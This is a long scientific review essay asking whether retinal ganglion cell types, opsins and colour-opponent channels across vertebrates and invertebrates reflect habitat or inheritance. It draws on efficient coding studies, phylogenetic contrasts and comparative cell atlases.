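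Even if selection caused the expansion, visual scenes may not have been the reason. Hahn and colleagues link it to the brain. The primate retina sends its output mainly to the thalamus, which supplies the visual cortex, while the mouse retina sends its output mainly to the superior colliculus. A large cortex can do its own processing and may work best with a detailed, fairly raw image. Baden adds that primates' ancestors lived in trees and needed to grasp branches accurately, and later to handle objects. These explanations rely on brain structure and behaviour, and they agree with the networks of Lindsey and colleagues, in which a deeper simulated brain led to a simpler retina even though the images stayed the same.

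### Chicks and lampreys

Birds suggest that daytime life and sharp sight, which they have, are not enough to produce a retina full of midget cells. Yamagata, Yan and Sanes (2021), in *A cell atlas of the chick retina based on single-cell transcriptomics*, sorted about 40,000 cells into 136 mature types, 41 of them ganglion cells. The most common ganglion cell type made up only 5.1 per cent of the total and the rarest 0.6 per cent. The researchers found a counterpart of mammals' light-sensitive ganglion cells, but no close relatives of midget, parasol or alpha cells.

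Failing to find a mammalian relative for a chick ganglion cell type is weaker evidence than finding one. Yamagata and colleagues took their ganglion cells from embryos five days before hatching, and bird genes are harder to match with mammal genes than mammal genes are with each other. Hahn and colleagues later assigned some chick ganglion cells to mammalian orthotypes and placed others in an extra group made up mostly of cells from non-mammals. They sampled only one bird, one reptile and one jawed fish, so they expect that adding more such species could improve the matches.

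The lamprey, a jawless fish, allows a much older comparison because its ancestors separated from those of jawed vertebrates more than 500 million years ago. In *Molecular characterization of the sea lamprey retina*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) identified 74 cell types from 21,474 cells. The lamprey's rods, cones and bipolar cells corresponded well to those of mice. Of its 41 ganglion cell types, 24 matched a type in the mouse, chicken or zebrafish, and the other 17 had no reliable match.

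| Class | Mouse | Macaque | Chick | Lamprey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoreceptors | 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Horizontal cells | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Bipolar cells | 15 | 12 | 22 | 8 |
| Amacrine cells | 63 | 34 | 59 | 15 |
| Ganglion cells | 46 | 18 | 41 | 41 |

These counts, from the chick and lamprey atlases, do not rise steadily from "simple" to "advanced" animals. The lamprey has as many ganglion cell types as the chick and more than twice as many as the macaque. But the totals depend on how many cells the researchers sampled. When Hahn and colleagues added about 185,000 human nuclei to earlier data, they found more than 30 further cell types, including ten ganglion cell types. The true gap between macaque and lamprey may therefore be smaller.

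Wang and colleagues think the unmatched lamprey cells probably reflect a different environment and way of life. That is possible, but two lineages that have evolved separately for 500 million years could also differ for many other reasons.

### From scenes to a predicted difference

These atlases show that ganglion cells differ between species, but not that the differences could have been predicted from habitat, because none included measurements of what the animals see. To test this directly, researchers would film two habitats from each animal's eye level, with its own eye movements and optical blur, and measure the noise in its photoreceptors, the number of axons in its optic nerve and the energy used by each spike. They would then calculate the best set of ganglion cells for each habitat before comparing the two sets with recordings. Gupta and colleagues did something similar for the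 upper and lower parts of the mouse retina, but the most developed predictions for whole sets of cell types concern primates.

In *The emergence of multiple retinal cell types through efficient coding of natural movies*, Ocko, Lindsey and colleagues (2018) calculated how two types of linear cell should share the encoding of natural movies, given a fixed number of spikes. Even in this simple model, the best two types resembled midget and parasol cells in their sensitivity to space and time, their spacing and their relative numbers.

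The model would be better evidence about habitats if it also explained the mouse's ganglion cells. Mice have counterparts of these cells, but in very different numbers and sizes. The reason could be the mouse's scenes, its noise, its smaller budget or what its brain does with the signals. One test would be to give the model mouse scenes but keep the primate budget. If it still produced large numbers of midget-like cells, the scenes could not be the main reason. If it produced the mouse's proportions, that would strongly support the input account.

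### Midget and parasol cells in human eyes

*Efficient coding by midget and parasol ganglion cells in the human retina* (Soto, Hsiang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on retinas from four human eyes that surgeons had removed because of cancer. The researchers studied hundreds of ganglion cells in each eye, according to *Scientists map how human retinal cells relay information to brain* (Dryden, 2020). They projected a flickering pattern onto the photoreceptors, recorded spikes with a grid of electrodes and calculated each cell's receptive field and response curve.

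WashU Medicine's *Efficient information coding in the human retina* describes consistent differences between the four types. On cells had briefer responses, larger receptive fields and lower firing thresholds than off cells, and they responded over a wider range. Parasol cells differed from midget cells in the first three of these ways.

Soto and colleagues then used these measurements to calculate how the cells would divide up naturalistic movies. Midget and parasol cells covered neighbouring ranges of spatial and temporal frequency, and each range contained equal signal power. The different response curves of on and off cells helped them cover more stimuli and convey more information with less energy. Whenever the team altered the cells' simulated behaviour, the code became less efficient.

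This is good evidence that human midget and parasol cells suit natural scenes, but weaker evidence that natural scenes shaped them, because altering existing cells tests only similar designs. A retina built like a bird's might do as well or better. The result also comes from one species. Most natural scenes have broadly similar power spectra, so if these proportions of cells are best for natural movies in general, it is puzzling that so few other animals have them.

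The energy estimates may also be too favourable, because ganglion cells can behave differently outside the body. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports that ganglion cells in awake mice generally fire at a high rate even without a stimulus. Many cells in isolated mouse retinas are silent most of the time, which makes their code look more economical. The same recordings are hard to make in people, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a retina uses the fewest possible spikes.

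### Movies that move like a gaze

Efficient coding also predicts that, when noise is low, neighbouring ganglion cells will be much less correlated than the points of the scene they respond to. Most earlier tests used flickering patterns or still photographs, but in natural viewing the image jumps across the retina whenever the animal shifts its gaze.

Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024) added these movements in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*. They recorded from isolated retinas of three marmosets (small monkeys) and eight mice. Each movie showed grey photographs for one second each, shifting them as the animal's gaze would. The gaze movements came from marmosets with their heads held still and from mice that moved freely. All the mouse photographs and most of the marmoset ones came from the same standard database, so the movies differed between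 species mainly in how the image moved, not in the habitat it showed.

Karamanlis and colleagues compared the correlation between the firing rates of each pair of cells with the correlation between the light at two points as far apart as the cells. For example, if the correlation were 0.6 for the light and 0.15 for the firing rates, the retina would have removed three quarters of the correlation. The results depended strongly on cell type. The table pairs each marmoset type with the mouse type in the same orthotype.

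| Response | Marmoset | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained, to dimming | Off midget: strongly decorrelated | Sustained off alpha: strongly decorrelated |
| Sustained, to brightening | On midget: partly decorrelated | Sustained on alpha: sizeable correlations |
| Transient, to dimming | Off parasol: partly decorrelated | Transient off alpha: the highest correlations |
| Transient, to brightening | On parasol: almost no decorrelation | Transient on alpha: sizeable correlations |

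They also measured how much information two cells duplicate. If the cells convey *I*<sub>i</sub> and *I*<sub>j</sub> separately and *I*<sub>ij</sub> together, the fractional redundancy is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{I_i + I_j - I_{ij}}{\min(I_i, I_j)}.$$

If each cell conveys 10 bits per second alone and the pair conveys 18, the redundancy is 2/10, or 20 per cent. Neighbouring parasol cells could exceed 20 per cent, while off midget cells often had no redundancy. With flickering random squares, redundancy was low in all four marmoset cell types, so the earlier kind of test would not have revealed the higher redundancy.

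The cause was how some cells add up light. In a linear cell, a bright patch and an equally dark patch in the centre of the receptive field cancel. Many ganglion cells instead receive signals from smaller subunits, probably bipolar cells, that pass on a signal only when it exceeds a threshold. Suppose an on cell has one subunit over a patch with brightness +1 relative to the average and another over a patch with brightness −1. The first passes on 1 and the second nothing, so the cell responds to the texture even though the average brightness has not changed. An off cell at the same place also responds, because its subunits pass on the dark patch. When the eye looks at a highly textured part of the scene, many such cells fire together. This explains why on and off parasol cells, which should have opposite responses, were often positively correlated.

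The sustained off cells decorrelated most in both marmosets and mice, although the two species have different habitats and the mouse cells are far larger relative to other cells in the same retina. This similarity favours inheritance as an explanation for how the type works. However, the most correlated type responds to brightening in the marmoset and to dimming in the mouse. Even two monkey species may differ. The marmoset's on parasol cells were more nonlinear than its off parasol cells, while earlier work on macaques found the reverse. Karamanlis and colleagues point out that differences in light level or other conditions might also explain that contrast.

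### Stronger surrounds that barely whiten

If the retina adapts its code to the current stimulus, the same cell should have a stronger surround during a natural movie than during white noise, a random flicker with no correlation between neighbouring squares.

In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) modelled 172 cells from two marmoset retinas. They fitted a model with a centre, a surround and a response curve to each cell twice, once for white noise and once for a natural movie with simulated eye movements. The cells were off midget, off parasol and on parasol cells, and a mixed group of large off cells that does not match a known type.

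Surrounds were stronger during the movie in all four groups, as the theory predicts. The centres of off midget cells also became larger, which fits the theory because the fine detail in a natural movie is weak compared with the noise. The movie was 25 per cent darker than the white noise, but this cannot explain the stronger surrounds, because dimming normally weakens them.

The stronger surrounds had surprisingly little effect on the movie's spectrum. Vystrčilová and colleagues passed the movie through each fitted receptive field and measured how much this flattened the spectrum. An artificial whitening filter with a centre of the same size produced 88 per cent of the change needed for a flat spectrum. The receptive fields of ON parasol cells produced about 10 per cent when fitted to the movie and 3 per cent when fitted to white noise. (The paper's discussion gives 13 and 5 per cent.) In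 the other three groups the effect was negligible.

These results seem surprising given those of Karamanlis and colleagues. On parasol cells are the only type whose receptive fields whiten the movie at all, yet their responses are the most correlated, while the least correlated responses come from Off midget cells, whose receptive fields do not whiten it. A receptive field fitted as a simple centre and surround therefore poorly predicts how much redundancy reaches the brain. The two teams share members and both worked in Göttingen, so a replication by another laboratory would be valuable.

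The change between stimuli also complicates comparisons between species. If one laboratory uses white noise on mice and another uses movies on monkeys, part of the difference they find may come from the stimulus. Researchers need to show each species the same stimuli before they can attribute a difference in receptive fields to habitat.

### What a defender of efficient coding can say

Noise probably does not explain the correlations in these recordings. The whitening theory allows correlated responses when noise is high, because several noisy cells that signal the same thing are more reliable together than one. But the movies were bright and high in contrast, and the cells responded almost identically to each repeat of a clip. In marmosets, the most correlated cell type was also the most reliable. Karamanlis and colleagues say correlated parasol cells could help correct noise in midget cells,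 but they doubt it because the two systems send their signals along separate pathways at different speeds.

A second reply is that some cells serve another purpose. A sudden burst from many parasol cells might signal to the brain that the gaze has landed on something with texture. One cell's firing rate depends on both brightness and texture, but a group that fires together could separate the two. Direction-selective cells, which respond to movement in one direction, are among the clearest feature detectors in the mouse retina, and their responses were sometimes even more correlated than the light. This explanation is plausible, but to confirm it, researchers would have to show that neurons in the brain use the joint firing, for example by disrupting its timing without changing how much each cell fires.

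Nonlinear cells may still be efficient. If the surround were as sensitive to fine texture as the centre, it could cancel the shared response. In real cells the surround often seems less sensitive, and the most efficient form of a nonlinear receptive field is still unclear. The retina may also whiten images in other ways. According to earlier work on salamanders, thresholds on the cells' output and small eye movements can both remove correlations. But the movies of Karamanlis and colleagues contained such eye movements, and strong correlations remained.

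Finally, a theory of the whole population should account for more than four types. Kling, Brackbill and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-type specific repertoire of responses to natural scenes in primate retinal ganglion cells*, note that the rarer primate types supply about a third of the fibres in the optic nerve. They recorded from 936 macaque cells of 12 types while showing 10,000 photographs for a tenth of a second each, and compared when the responses peaked and how long they lasted. Most types had largely distinct responses, as one would expect if they convey different information, but two cells can also convey the same information at different times.

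Together, the recordings are evidence against the claim that every ganglion cell whitens the scene. They do not refute the weaker claim that scenes influence the code, since off midget cells remove most of the correlation and all the marmoset surrounds changed with the stimulus. But a theory that treats whitening as the goal of some cell types and feature detection as the goal of others must predict which types have which goal.

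### Related species are not separate experiments

Related species inherit many traits from a common ancestor, so even a perfect match between habitat and ganglion cells might not mean that habitat shaped the cells. Suppose four monkey species are active by day and four rodent species are active at night. All the monkeys have many midget-like cells, and none of the rodents do. Having many of these cells would correlate perfectly with daytime activity across the eight species, but a single increase in their number in the monkeys' ancestor could have produced the correlation. Any other trait that separates the monkeys from the rodents, such as cortex size, would correlate with the cells just as well.

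Biologists deal with this by comparing changes along the family tree instead of counting species. One common method, called independent contrasts, begins with two closely related species that have trait values *x*₁ and *x*₂. If they have evolved separately for *t*₁ and *t*₂ million years since their common ancestor, the contrast is

$$\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{t_1 + t_2}}.$$

Dividing by the square root makes old and recent pairs comparable, because a trait that drifts at random typically changes in proportion to the square root of time. Suppose two species have surround strengths of 0.6 and 0.4. If they separated 4 million years ago, they have had 8 million years of separate evolution between them, and the contrast is 0.2/√8, or about 0.07. If they separated 25 million years ago, the contrast is about 0.03, because random drift had longer to produce the same gap. The researcher calculates contrasts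 for a habitat statistic the same way and checks whether large changes in habitat go with large changes in the trait.

The method also estimates values for ancestors and compares those, so eight species give seven contrasts. In the monkey and rodent example, three contrasts are within the monkeys, three are within the rodents and one is between the two groups. Only the last involves a change in daylight, so the apparently perfect correlation across eight species is based on one event.

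Random drift may be the wrong assumption for retinas. Under random drift, the squared difference between two species grows in proportion to the time since they separated. Hahn and colleagues found that squared differences in gene expression grew much more slowly, as time raised to a power between 0.23 and 0.35. With a power of 0.3, the squared difference only doubles when the separation time is ten times as long. The standard formula would then shrink the contrasts of old pairs too far. Receptive fields may not follow the same curve as gene expression, so a researcher would have to fit a model of change to them as well.

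A convincing study would compare several lineages that moved into a new habitat independently. It would measure the same orthotype in each species with the same stimuli, and include eye size, brain size and behaviour as rival explanations. The comparison by Karamanlis and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of habitat, because two species provide only one contrast and marmosets and mice differ in nearly all of these respects.

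Comparisons within smaller groups are more promising. Baden notes that owls, which are mostly active at night, have fewer photoreceptor types and fewer neurons in the inner retina than most day-active birds. In other groups too, animals with more photoreceptor types tend to have more complex retinas, which suggests that the link does not depend on one shared ancestor. However, these comparisons relate two parts of the eye without relating either to measured scenes.

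The missing test could compare the house mouse, which is mostly active at night, with a relative that is active by day, the four-striped grass mouse. The atlas of Hahn and colleagues includes both species. Because the grass mouse sees brighter scenes, its ganglion cells should have smaller centres and stronger surrounds than the matching cells in the house mouse, even when both species see the same test patterns. If several other pairs of day-active and night-active relatives differed in the same way, inheritance from a common ancestor would be an unlikely explanation.

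## Do colour channels follow the light and objects in a habitat?

Many studies have compared opsins in closely related fish that live in different light, but research on ganglion cells still lacks such comparisons. Water absorbs some wavelengths more than others, so light changes in colour as well as brightness with depth. Opsins are also easier to compare than receptive fields, because a laboratory can make the protein from a fish's gene and measure which wavelengths it absorbs.

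Colour vision depends on which wavelengths each class of receptor absorbs, how many classes there are, and how later neurons combine the receptors' signals. A habitat could shape one of these without affecting the others. For instance, a fish's pigments could match the light in its water even if it inherited its number of cone classes from an ancestor that lived elsewhere.

### Pigments at different depths

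Each opsin surrounds a small molecule, the chromophore, that absorbs light. The amino acids around the chromophore affect the wavelength it absorbs best, called the pigment's peak. Luk, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2016), in *Modulation of thermal noise and spectral sensitivity in Lake Baikal cottoid fish*, studied the rod pigments of sculpins in Lake Baikal, Siberia. The lake is 1,600 metres deep and has enough oxygen for fish at every depth.

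| Species | Usual depth | Peak of rod pigment |
|---|---|---|
| *Paracottus kneri* | 1 to 5 m | 516 nm |
| *Paracottus jettelesi* | 1 to 120 m | 505 nm |
| *Cottocomephorus inermis* | 50 to 450 m | 495 nm |
| *Abyssocottus korotneffi* | 400 to 1,500 m | 484 nm |

These species all have the same chromophore, so the 32 nm difference must come from the opsin. In computer models of the molecules, three amino acid changes near the chromophore account for much of the difference between the shallowest and deepest species. The peak in the sculpins' common ancestor was probably near 505 nm, so some descendants' pigments shifted towards red and others towards blue.

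The usual explanation for such shifts is that the light remaining in deep water is mostly blue. Luk and colleagues investigated another possibility, that bluer pigments are less noisy. Heat occasionally triggers a pigment molecule in the dark, and the rod then signals light that isn't there. These false signals matter most where real light is scarce. A pigment that absorbs shorter wavelengths should produce fewer of them, because it takes more energy to trigger. In the models, the energy barrier was 5.4 kilocalories per mole higher in the deepest species than in the shallowest. Both explanations attribute the shifts to the light at each depth, but the second depends on how dim it is rather than on its colour.

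Murky water helps to distinguish colour matching from a need for less noise, because light there can become redder with depth. Seehausen and colleagues (2008) reported that deeper-living cichlids in Lake Victoria tended to have a version of the red-sensitive cone opsin with peak sensitivity at a wavelength about 15 nanometres longer than in their shallow-water relatives. Colour matching predicts this shift and a need for less noise predicts the opposite, although the comparison involves cones, not rods. *Visual adaptation in Lake Victoria cichlid fishes* (Terai, Miyagi and colleagues, 2017) describes depth-related variation in both rod and cone opsins among species from the lake's sandy and muddy bottoms.

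A fish can also change its colour sensitivity by making more of one opsin and less of another. *The genomic basis of cichlid fish adaptation within the deepwater “twilight zone”* reports that the group containing Lake Malawi's *Diplotaxodon* cichlids lives at depths of 50 to 220 metres. *Widespread Genetic Signals of Visual System Adaptation in Deepwater Cichlid Fishes* reports that rod opsin made up 94.5 per cent of opsin gene activity in one *Diplotaxodon* species and 99.3 per cent in another group. Nearly all of the rest came from green-sensitive cone opsins. The opsins for red, blue and ultraviolet light together contributed less than 0.1 per cent of cone opsin activity.

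Deep-living fish from separate lineages have evolved similar visual pigments. *Rhodopsin in the Dark Hot Sea* describes a snailfish from a deep-sea hydrothermal vent whose rod pigment's absorption peaks at 480 nm. At nine positions known to affect the peak, its opsin has the same amino acids as the opsins of two deep-living Baikal sculpins and the slimehead, an ocean fish. If the ancestor of the Baikal sculpins did have a pigment with a peak near 505 nm, its deep-living descendants must have evolved their blue-shifted pigments separately from the ocean fish.

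The pattern extends beyond fish to amphipods, which are small crustaceans. In *The diversity of opsins in Lake Baikal amphipods* (Drozdova, Kizenko and colleagues, 2021), deeper-living amphipods had fewer long-wavelength opsins. Amphipods colonised the lake at least twice, and both lineages are still there.

*Vision using multiple distinct rod opsins in deep-sea fishes* (Musilova, Cortesi and colleagues, 2019) compared fish on a larger scale, analysing the genomes of 101 species with a method that, like independent contrasts, allows for shared ancestry. Deeper-living species had significantly fewer genes for red-sensitive opsins, and 28 of the 34 species with no such genes live in the deep sea. But gene loss is weaker evidence of adaptation than a shifted peak, because a gene the animal no longer needs can decay without harming it.

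A change of habitat does not always change the opsins. Some blennies live underwater, some move between water and land, and some live mostly on land. *Opsin gene evolution in aquatic, amphibious and terrestrial blennies (Blenniidae)* (Cortesi, Cheney and colleagues, 2026) compared nine species and found few changes in opsin sequence and no correlation between cone opsins and habitat. This may be because very shallow water lets through most colours, so moving onto land changes the available light less than moving into deep water does.

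### Bees and flowers

Honeybees have receptors for ultraviolet, blue and green light, with peaks near 344, 436 and 544 nm. In the early 1990s Lars Chittka and Randolf Menzel calculated which three receptors would best distinguish flower colours, and the result was close to the receptors bees have. One possible explanation is that bee vision adapted to flowers.

In *Does Bee Color Vision Predate the Evolution of Flower Color?* (1996), Chittka tested whether bee colour vision evolved in response to flowers by comparing bees with arthropods whose ancestors had separated from theirs before flowers existed. Many other insects and some crustaceans have colour receptors similar to those of bees. The simplest reconstruction places these receptors in a common ancestor that lived hundreds of millions of years before flowering plants spread, so flowers can't be the original reason for them. Flowers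 may have helped keep the receptors tuned to the same wavelengths, but even this is hard to establish because insects that never visit flowers have similar receptors.

Flowers may instead have adapted to bee vision. In 2012 Dyer and colleagues found that the reflectance of many Australian flowers changes sharply at the wavelengths bees distinguish best, as it does in flowers elsewhere, even though Australia's plants evolved in long isolation. If the flowers did adapt, ancestry would explain the bees' receptors, and those receptors would explain part of what bees now see. This complicates any test that compares a code with present-day scenes, because flower colours, unlike the woodland contrasts that flies see, can evolve to suit the animal's visual system.

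### Many pigments in the dark

Evidence from fishes is mixed on whether the number of receptor classes depends on the range of colours in the surrounding light. If it did, deep-sea species should have the fewest classes. *Evolution of the Nonvisual and Visual Opsin Gene Repertoire in Ray-Finned Fishes* reports that species from dim or dark places have fewer opsin genes. But Musilova and colleagues found no relation between depth and the total number of visual opsin genes, and their deep-sea sample included the vertebrate with the most such genes.

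That fish, the silver spinyfin, has genes for two cone opsins and 38 rod opsins. Most vertebrates have one rod opsin, which leaves them colour-blind in dim light. A related spinyfin has 18 rod opsins, the tube-eye has six and the glacier lanternfish has five. These fish belong to three lineages that gained the extra genes separately. Adult silver spinyfins use up to 14 of their rod opsins, and larvae use up to seven.

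The pigments' calculated peaks range from 444 to 519 nm, while those of other deep-sea fish usually lie between 477 and 490 nm. The wider range covers most of the daylight left at 500 metres (432 to 507 nm) and most of the light that deep-sea animals produce (420 to 520 nm). Rod opsins in the spinyfin family also have an unusually high proportion of mutations that alter the protein, which suggests selection favoured new versions.

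The purpose of the new versions is less clear. In visual models by Musilova and colleagues, one pigment was enough to detect either a dark silhouette or a glowing animal against faint daylight. Two pigments, each matched to one animal's glow, worked best for telling two glowing animals apart. Several pigments could therefore help with several kinds of glow, so the objects in the habitat might matter more than the background light. But none of the models explained why 14 would be useful. The spinyfin's rods are also so long that a single pigment could absorb light across nearly the whole range of wavelengths.

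The fish may not see colours. In Science News' *Deep-sea fishes’ eye chemistry might let them see colors in near darkness*, the vision scientist Almut Kelber points out that colour vision would require different opsins in different rods. If each rod contains a mixture, the mixture probably just helps the fish detect fainter light. Behavioural tests could show whether they see colour, but most of these fish die from the change in pressure on the way to the surface.

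### Fruit, leaves and the third cone

All vertebrate visual opsins belong to five families, which *Evolution of vertebrate retinal photoreception* (Lamb, 2009) traces to a single ancestral gene. Four are cone opsins, and the fifth, the rod opsin, arose from one of them. Mammals kept only two classes of cone, but a gene duplication later gave apes and Old World monkeys a third. Their cones are most sensitive near 430, 535 and 562 nm. The usual explanations for the number of cone types in primates concern food.

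In the fruit account, the third cone helps a primate find ripe fruit among green leaves; in the leaf account, it helps the primate find young leaves, which are often reddish in the tropics. Biologists test both accounts by measuring the light that fruit and leaves reflect, calculating how the cones would respond, and checking whether the food stands out from mature leaves. Sumner and Mollon did this in 2000 and found that the pigments of Old World primates are close to ideal for finding either food. Because nearly the same pigments suit both tasks, biologists cannot tell from the pigments which food mattered.

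In 2001 Dominy and Lucas compared what four primate species ate in Kibale Forest, Uganda. The fruits generally differed from mature leaves in brightness and on both the blue–yellow and red–green axes, so an animal with two cone classes could have found many of them. The edible leaves differed only on the red–green axis, and redder leaves tended to be more tender and richer in protein. Dominy and Lucas concluded that leaves, which matter most when fruit is scarce, gave the third cone its unique value. This is evidence about why the cone is useful today, but it may first have been useful for a different reason.

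Monkeys in Central and South America provide a better experiment because, in most species, animals with two cone classes and animals with three live in the same troop, see the same trees and share the same recent ancestry. In these species, the gene for the longer-wavelength opsin has several versions and lies on the X chromosome. Males have one X chromosome and therefore two cone classes, while a female that inherits two different versions has three.

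Melin and colleagues followed 72 wild capuchins in Costa Rica for 14 months and reported in 2017 that those with three cone classes ate conspicuously coloured fruit faster. This is direct evidence for the fruit account, but the benefit depends on the task. Earlier work found that capuchins with two cone classes were better at catching camouflaged insects. Hiramatsu and colleagues found in 2008 that spider monkeys with three cone classes gathered fruit no more efficiently than those with two, and that brightness was a better guide to the fruit at close range. In 2014 Fedigan and colleagues found no reproductive advantage for female capuchins with three cone classes.

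These studies explain how a third cone class could be useful, but not why a lineage has three rather than two or four. Howler monkeys, which eat many leaves, gained three cone classes in both sexes through a separate gene duplication. This fits the leaf account, but two duplications are too few for a statistical comparison. Birds that find fruit in similar forests never lost the original four cone classes. Baden counts seven types of photoreceptor in a typical bird, including the rods and an extra pair called the double cone. Since all of these animals find food in similar forests, the differences in number depend heavily on which genes each lineage lost or duplicated.

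### Why overlapping cones lead to opponent channels

Efficient coding makes its clearest prediction about how neurons combine the cones' signals. Different classes of cone respond similarly to most scenes, partly because a bright surface usually reflects more light at all wavelengths and partly because the cones absorb overlapping ranges of wavelengths. *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure in natural environments* (Tabandeh and Spitschan, 2026) measured 671 indoor and outdoor scenes and found that the amounts of light available to different human photoreceptors were almost perfectly correlated across scenes. The lowest correlation was 0.973, between green and blue cones in rooms without windows.

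To see how a retina could remove this redundancy, take two cone signals, *L* and *M*, measured from their averages. Suppose each has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9. If both signals follow a normal distribution, sending them separately repeats about 1.2 bits of information each time. The retina could instead send a sum and a difference:

$$B = \frac{L+M}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad D = \frac{L-M}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

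The variance of *B* is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/2 = 1.9, and that of *D* is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9)/2 = 0.1. Their covariance is half the variance of *L* minus half the variance of *M*, which is zero, so the two channels are uncorrelated. The brightness channel *B* carries 95 per cent of the total variance, and the opponent channel *D* carries the other 5 per cent.

Noise easily obscures the small opponent signal. If each cone adds noise with a variance of 0.05, the signal-to-noise ratio is 38 for brightness and 2 for colour. If dimmer light makes the noise four times as large relative to the signal, the ratios fall to 9.5 and 0.5. A retina in poor light should therefore stop encoding colour before brightness, which may help explain why early, mostly nocturnal mammals could lose cone classes without much harm.

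The same method works for any number of cones. Principal components analysis finds the weighted sum with the most variance, then the sum with the most remaining variance that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Multiplying the weights of any two components cone by cone and adding the products gives zero. If every pair of cones is positively correlated, the largest component must have weights of the same sign on all cones, because giving two cones opposite signs would reduce its variance. Every other component must then have both positive and negative weights for the products to add up to zero. Three cones therefore give one brightness channel and two opponent channels.

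As an invented example, suppose that the red, green and blue cone signals each have a variance of 1. The correlation is 0.98 between red and green, and 0.8 between blue and each of the other two.

| Channel | Red weight | Green weight | Blue weight | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 90.8% |
| Yellow minus blue | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.84 | 8.6% |
| Red minus green | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.7% |

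Buchsbaum and Gottschalk derived channels of this kind for the human eye in 1983 and found that they matched the opponent colours people perceive well. In 1998 Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao tested the idea on natural scenes, after measuring the spectrum of light at each point. They took the logarithm of each cone's response, so that halving the light changed every cone's signal by the same amount. The principal components were close to a plain sum of the three cones' signals, yellow minus blue, and red minus green.

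This result depends on the cones as well as the scenes. Cones with overlapping sensitivities absorb some of the same light, so their responses would be correlated even if light at each wavelength varied independently. Some opponency therefore follows from an animal's inherited receptors, whatever it looks at. The number of channels also depends on the number of cone types, while the scenes help determine the weights and each channel's share of the variance.

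Decorrelation does not require a brightness channel either. In the example with two cones, the signals 1.94*L* − 1.22*M* and 1.94*M* − 1.22*L* are also uncorrelated and have equal variance, and both are opponent. Principal components analysis excludes this solution because it puts as much variance as possible into one channel. That would suit a retina that can give more cells to brightness than to colour, but this is an assumption about the retina that does not follow from the scenes. A code may also preserve colour only when colour is useful, as in the artificial networks of Harris and colleagues, where opponency became rare once colour stopped helping with the task.

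### Zebrafish cones and underwater light

Zebrafish still have all four ancestral cone classes. In *Ancestral circuits for vertebrate color vision emerge at the first retinal synapse*, Yoshimatsu, Bartel and colleagues (2021) measured what these cones pass on to the next cells. They bred larvae with a fluorescent calcium sensor in the cones' output terminals, then flashed lights of 13 different colours into the living fish's eyes. They analysed 172 to 410 recordings from each cone class.

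Red and ultraviolet cones responded roughly as their opsins predicted. Green and blue cones were strongly opponent, and their responses changed direction at about 523 nm in green cones and 483 nm in blue ones. The opponency disappeared when the researchers used a drug to cut off the horizontal cells, so the fish starts comparing colours at the first connection in its retina.

Yoshimatsu and colleagues then compared the cones' responses with 30,000 spectra of light from 30 underwater scenes in northern India. The first three principal components accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in these spectra.

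| Component of underwater light | Closest signal in the fish | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First (brightness) | Red cones | More than 0.99 |
| Second (one colour contrast) | Green cones | 0.99 |
| Third (another colour contrast) | Difference between green and blue cones | 0.95 |

Red and green cones alone captured at least 91.3 per cent of the variation. This is among the best matches between a code and a habitat in any animal, and it did not depend on adjusting the cones' measured responses to fit the water. But the high correlations don't show that the tuning is exact. Blue cones' responses change direction at a wavelength 40 nanometres shorter than green cones' responses do, yet their correlation with the second component is 0.94. Because natural spectra are smooth, many receptors that compare short wavelengths with long ones would match that component well.

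The fit also has limits that input does not explain and that seem to come from the wiring. No cone carries the third component by itself, so the fish would have to compare green and blue cones later in the pathway to obtain it. When the researchers tried to make the blue cones match this component in a model of the horizontal cell network, the green cones matched the second component less well. In a compatible result, *Data-Driven Models of Efficient Chromatic Coding in the Outer Retina* finds that its network encodes the habitat's colours efficiently but could improve with more inhibition in later layers.

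Ultraviolet cones contribute little to any of the three components. Yoshimatsu and colleagues suggest that these cones mainly detect prey, which are too rare in the scenes to affect the analysis. In *From water to land* (2024), Baden argues that fish use different classes of cone for different behaviours. Water filters colours more strongly with distance, so the class of cone that responds best can indicate more than an object's colour. Air lacks this effect, and Baden links the move onto land to new kinds of photoreceptor and new circuits. The same layer of cells can therefore contain both an efficient code for colour and a set of separate detectors.

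A comparison with fruit flies makes the zebrafish match less likely to be a coincidence. Yoshimatsu and colleagues compared published recordings from fly photoreceptors with 4,000 spectra from fields and forests. One receptor correlated with the first component at more than 0.99, another with the second at 0.93, and a combination of three with the third at 0.72. The fly's receptors responded to shorter wavelengths than the fish's, as expected from the bluer light above water. Fly and vertebrate eyes evolved separately, but according to *Horizontal-cell like Dm9 neurons in Drosophila modulate photoreceptor output to supply multiple*, both can form opponent signals in the photoreceptor terminals. The comparison supports an effect of input on colour channels, but it covers only two species and four terrestrial scenes.

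Other vertebrates compare colours at different stages of visual processing. *Spectral inference reveals principal cone-integration rules of the zebrafish inner retina* describes how primates compare blue with yellow in the retina but probably need the brain to separate red from green reliably, because red and green cones differ only in their opsins. The statistics of natural light can explain why both comparisons are useful, and the history of the opsin genes explains where neurons compute them.

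Bird ganglion cells are harder to fit into the theory because they combine brightness and colour signals. Seifert, Roberts and colleagues (2023) found this in chicks (*Birds multiplex spectral and temporal visual information via retinal On- and Off-channels*), so not all vertebrates separate brightness from colour early.

### Twelve receptors on a coral reef

Mantis shrimps, which are predatory crustaceans, have as many as 12 classes of colour receptor. Most animals, including many fish on the same reefs, have two to four, and further classes add little ability to distinguish colours. If the light on reefs has only a few important components, like the light in the zebrafish's water, efficient coding doesn't obviously explain why mantis shrimps have 12 classes.

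The receptors lie in four rows of a band across the middle of each eye. *Spectral tuning and signaling of diverse and far red–sensitive rhodopsins in mantis* (2026) describes three tiers of cells in each row, with the upper cells filtering the light that reaches the lower ones. Two rows also have coloured filters between tiers. Together, the receptors sample wavelengths from about 300 to 700 nm in narrow bands.

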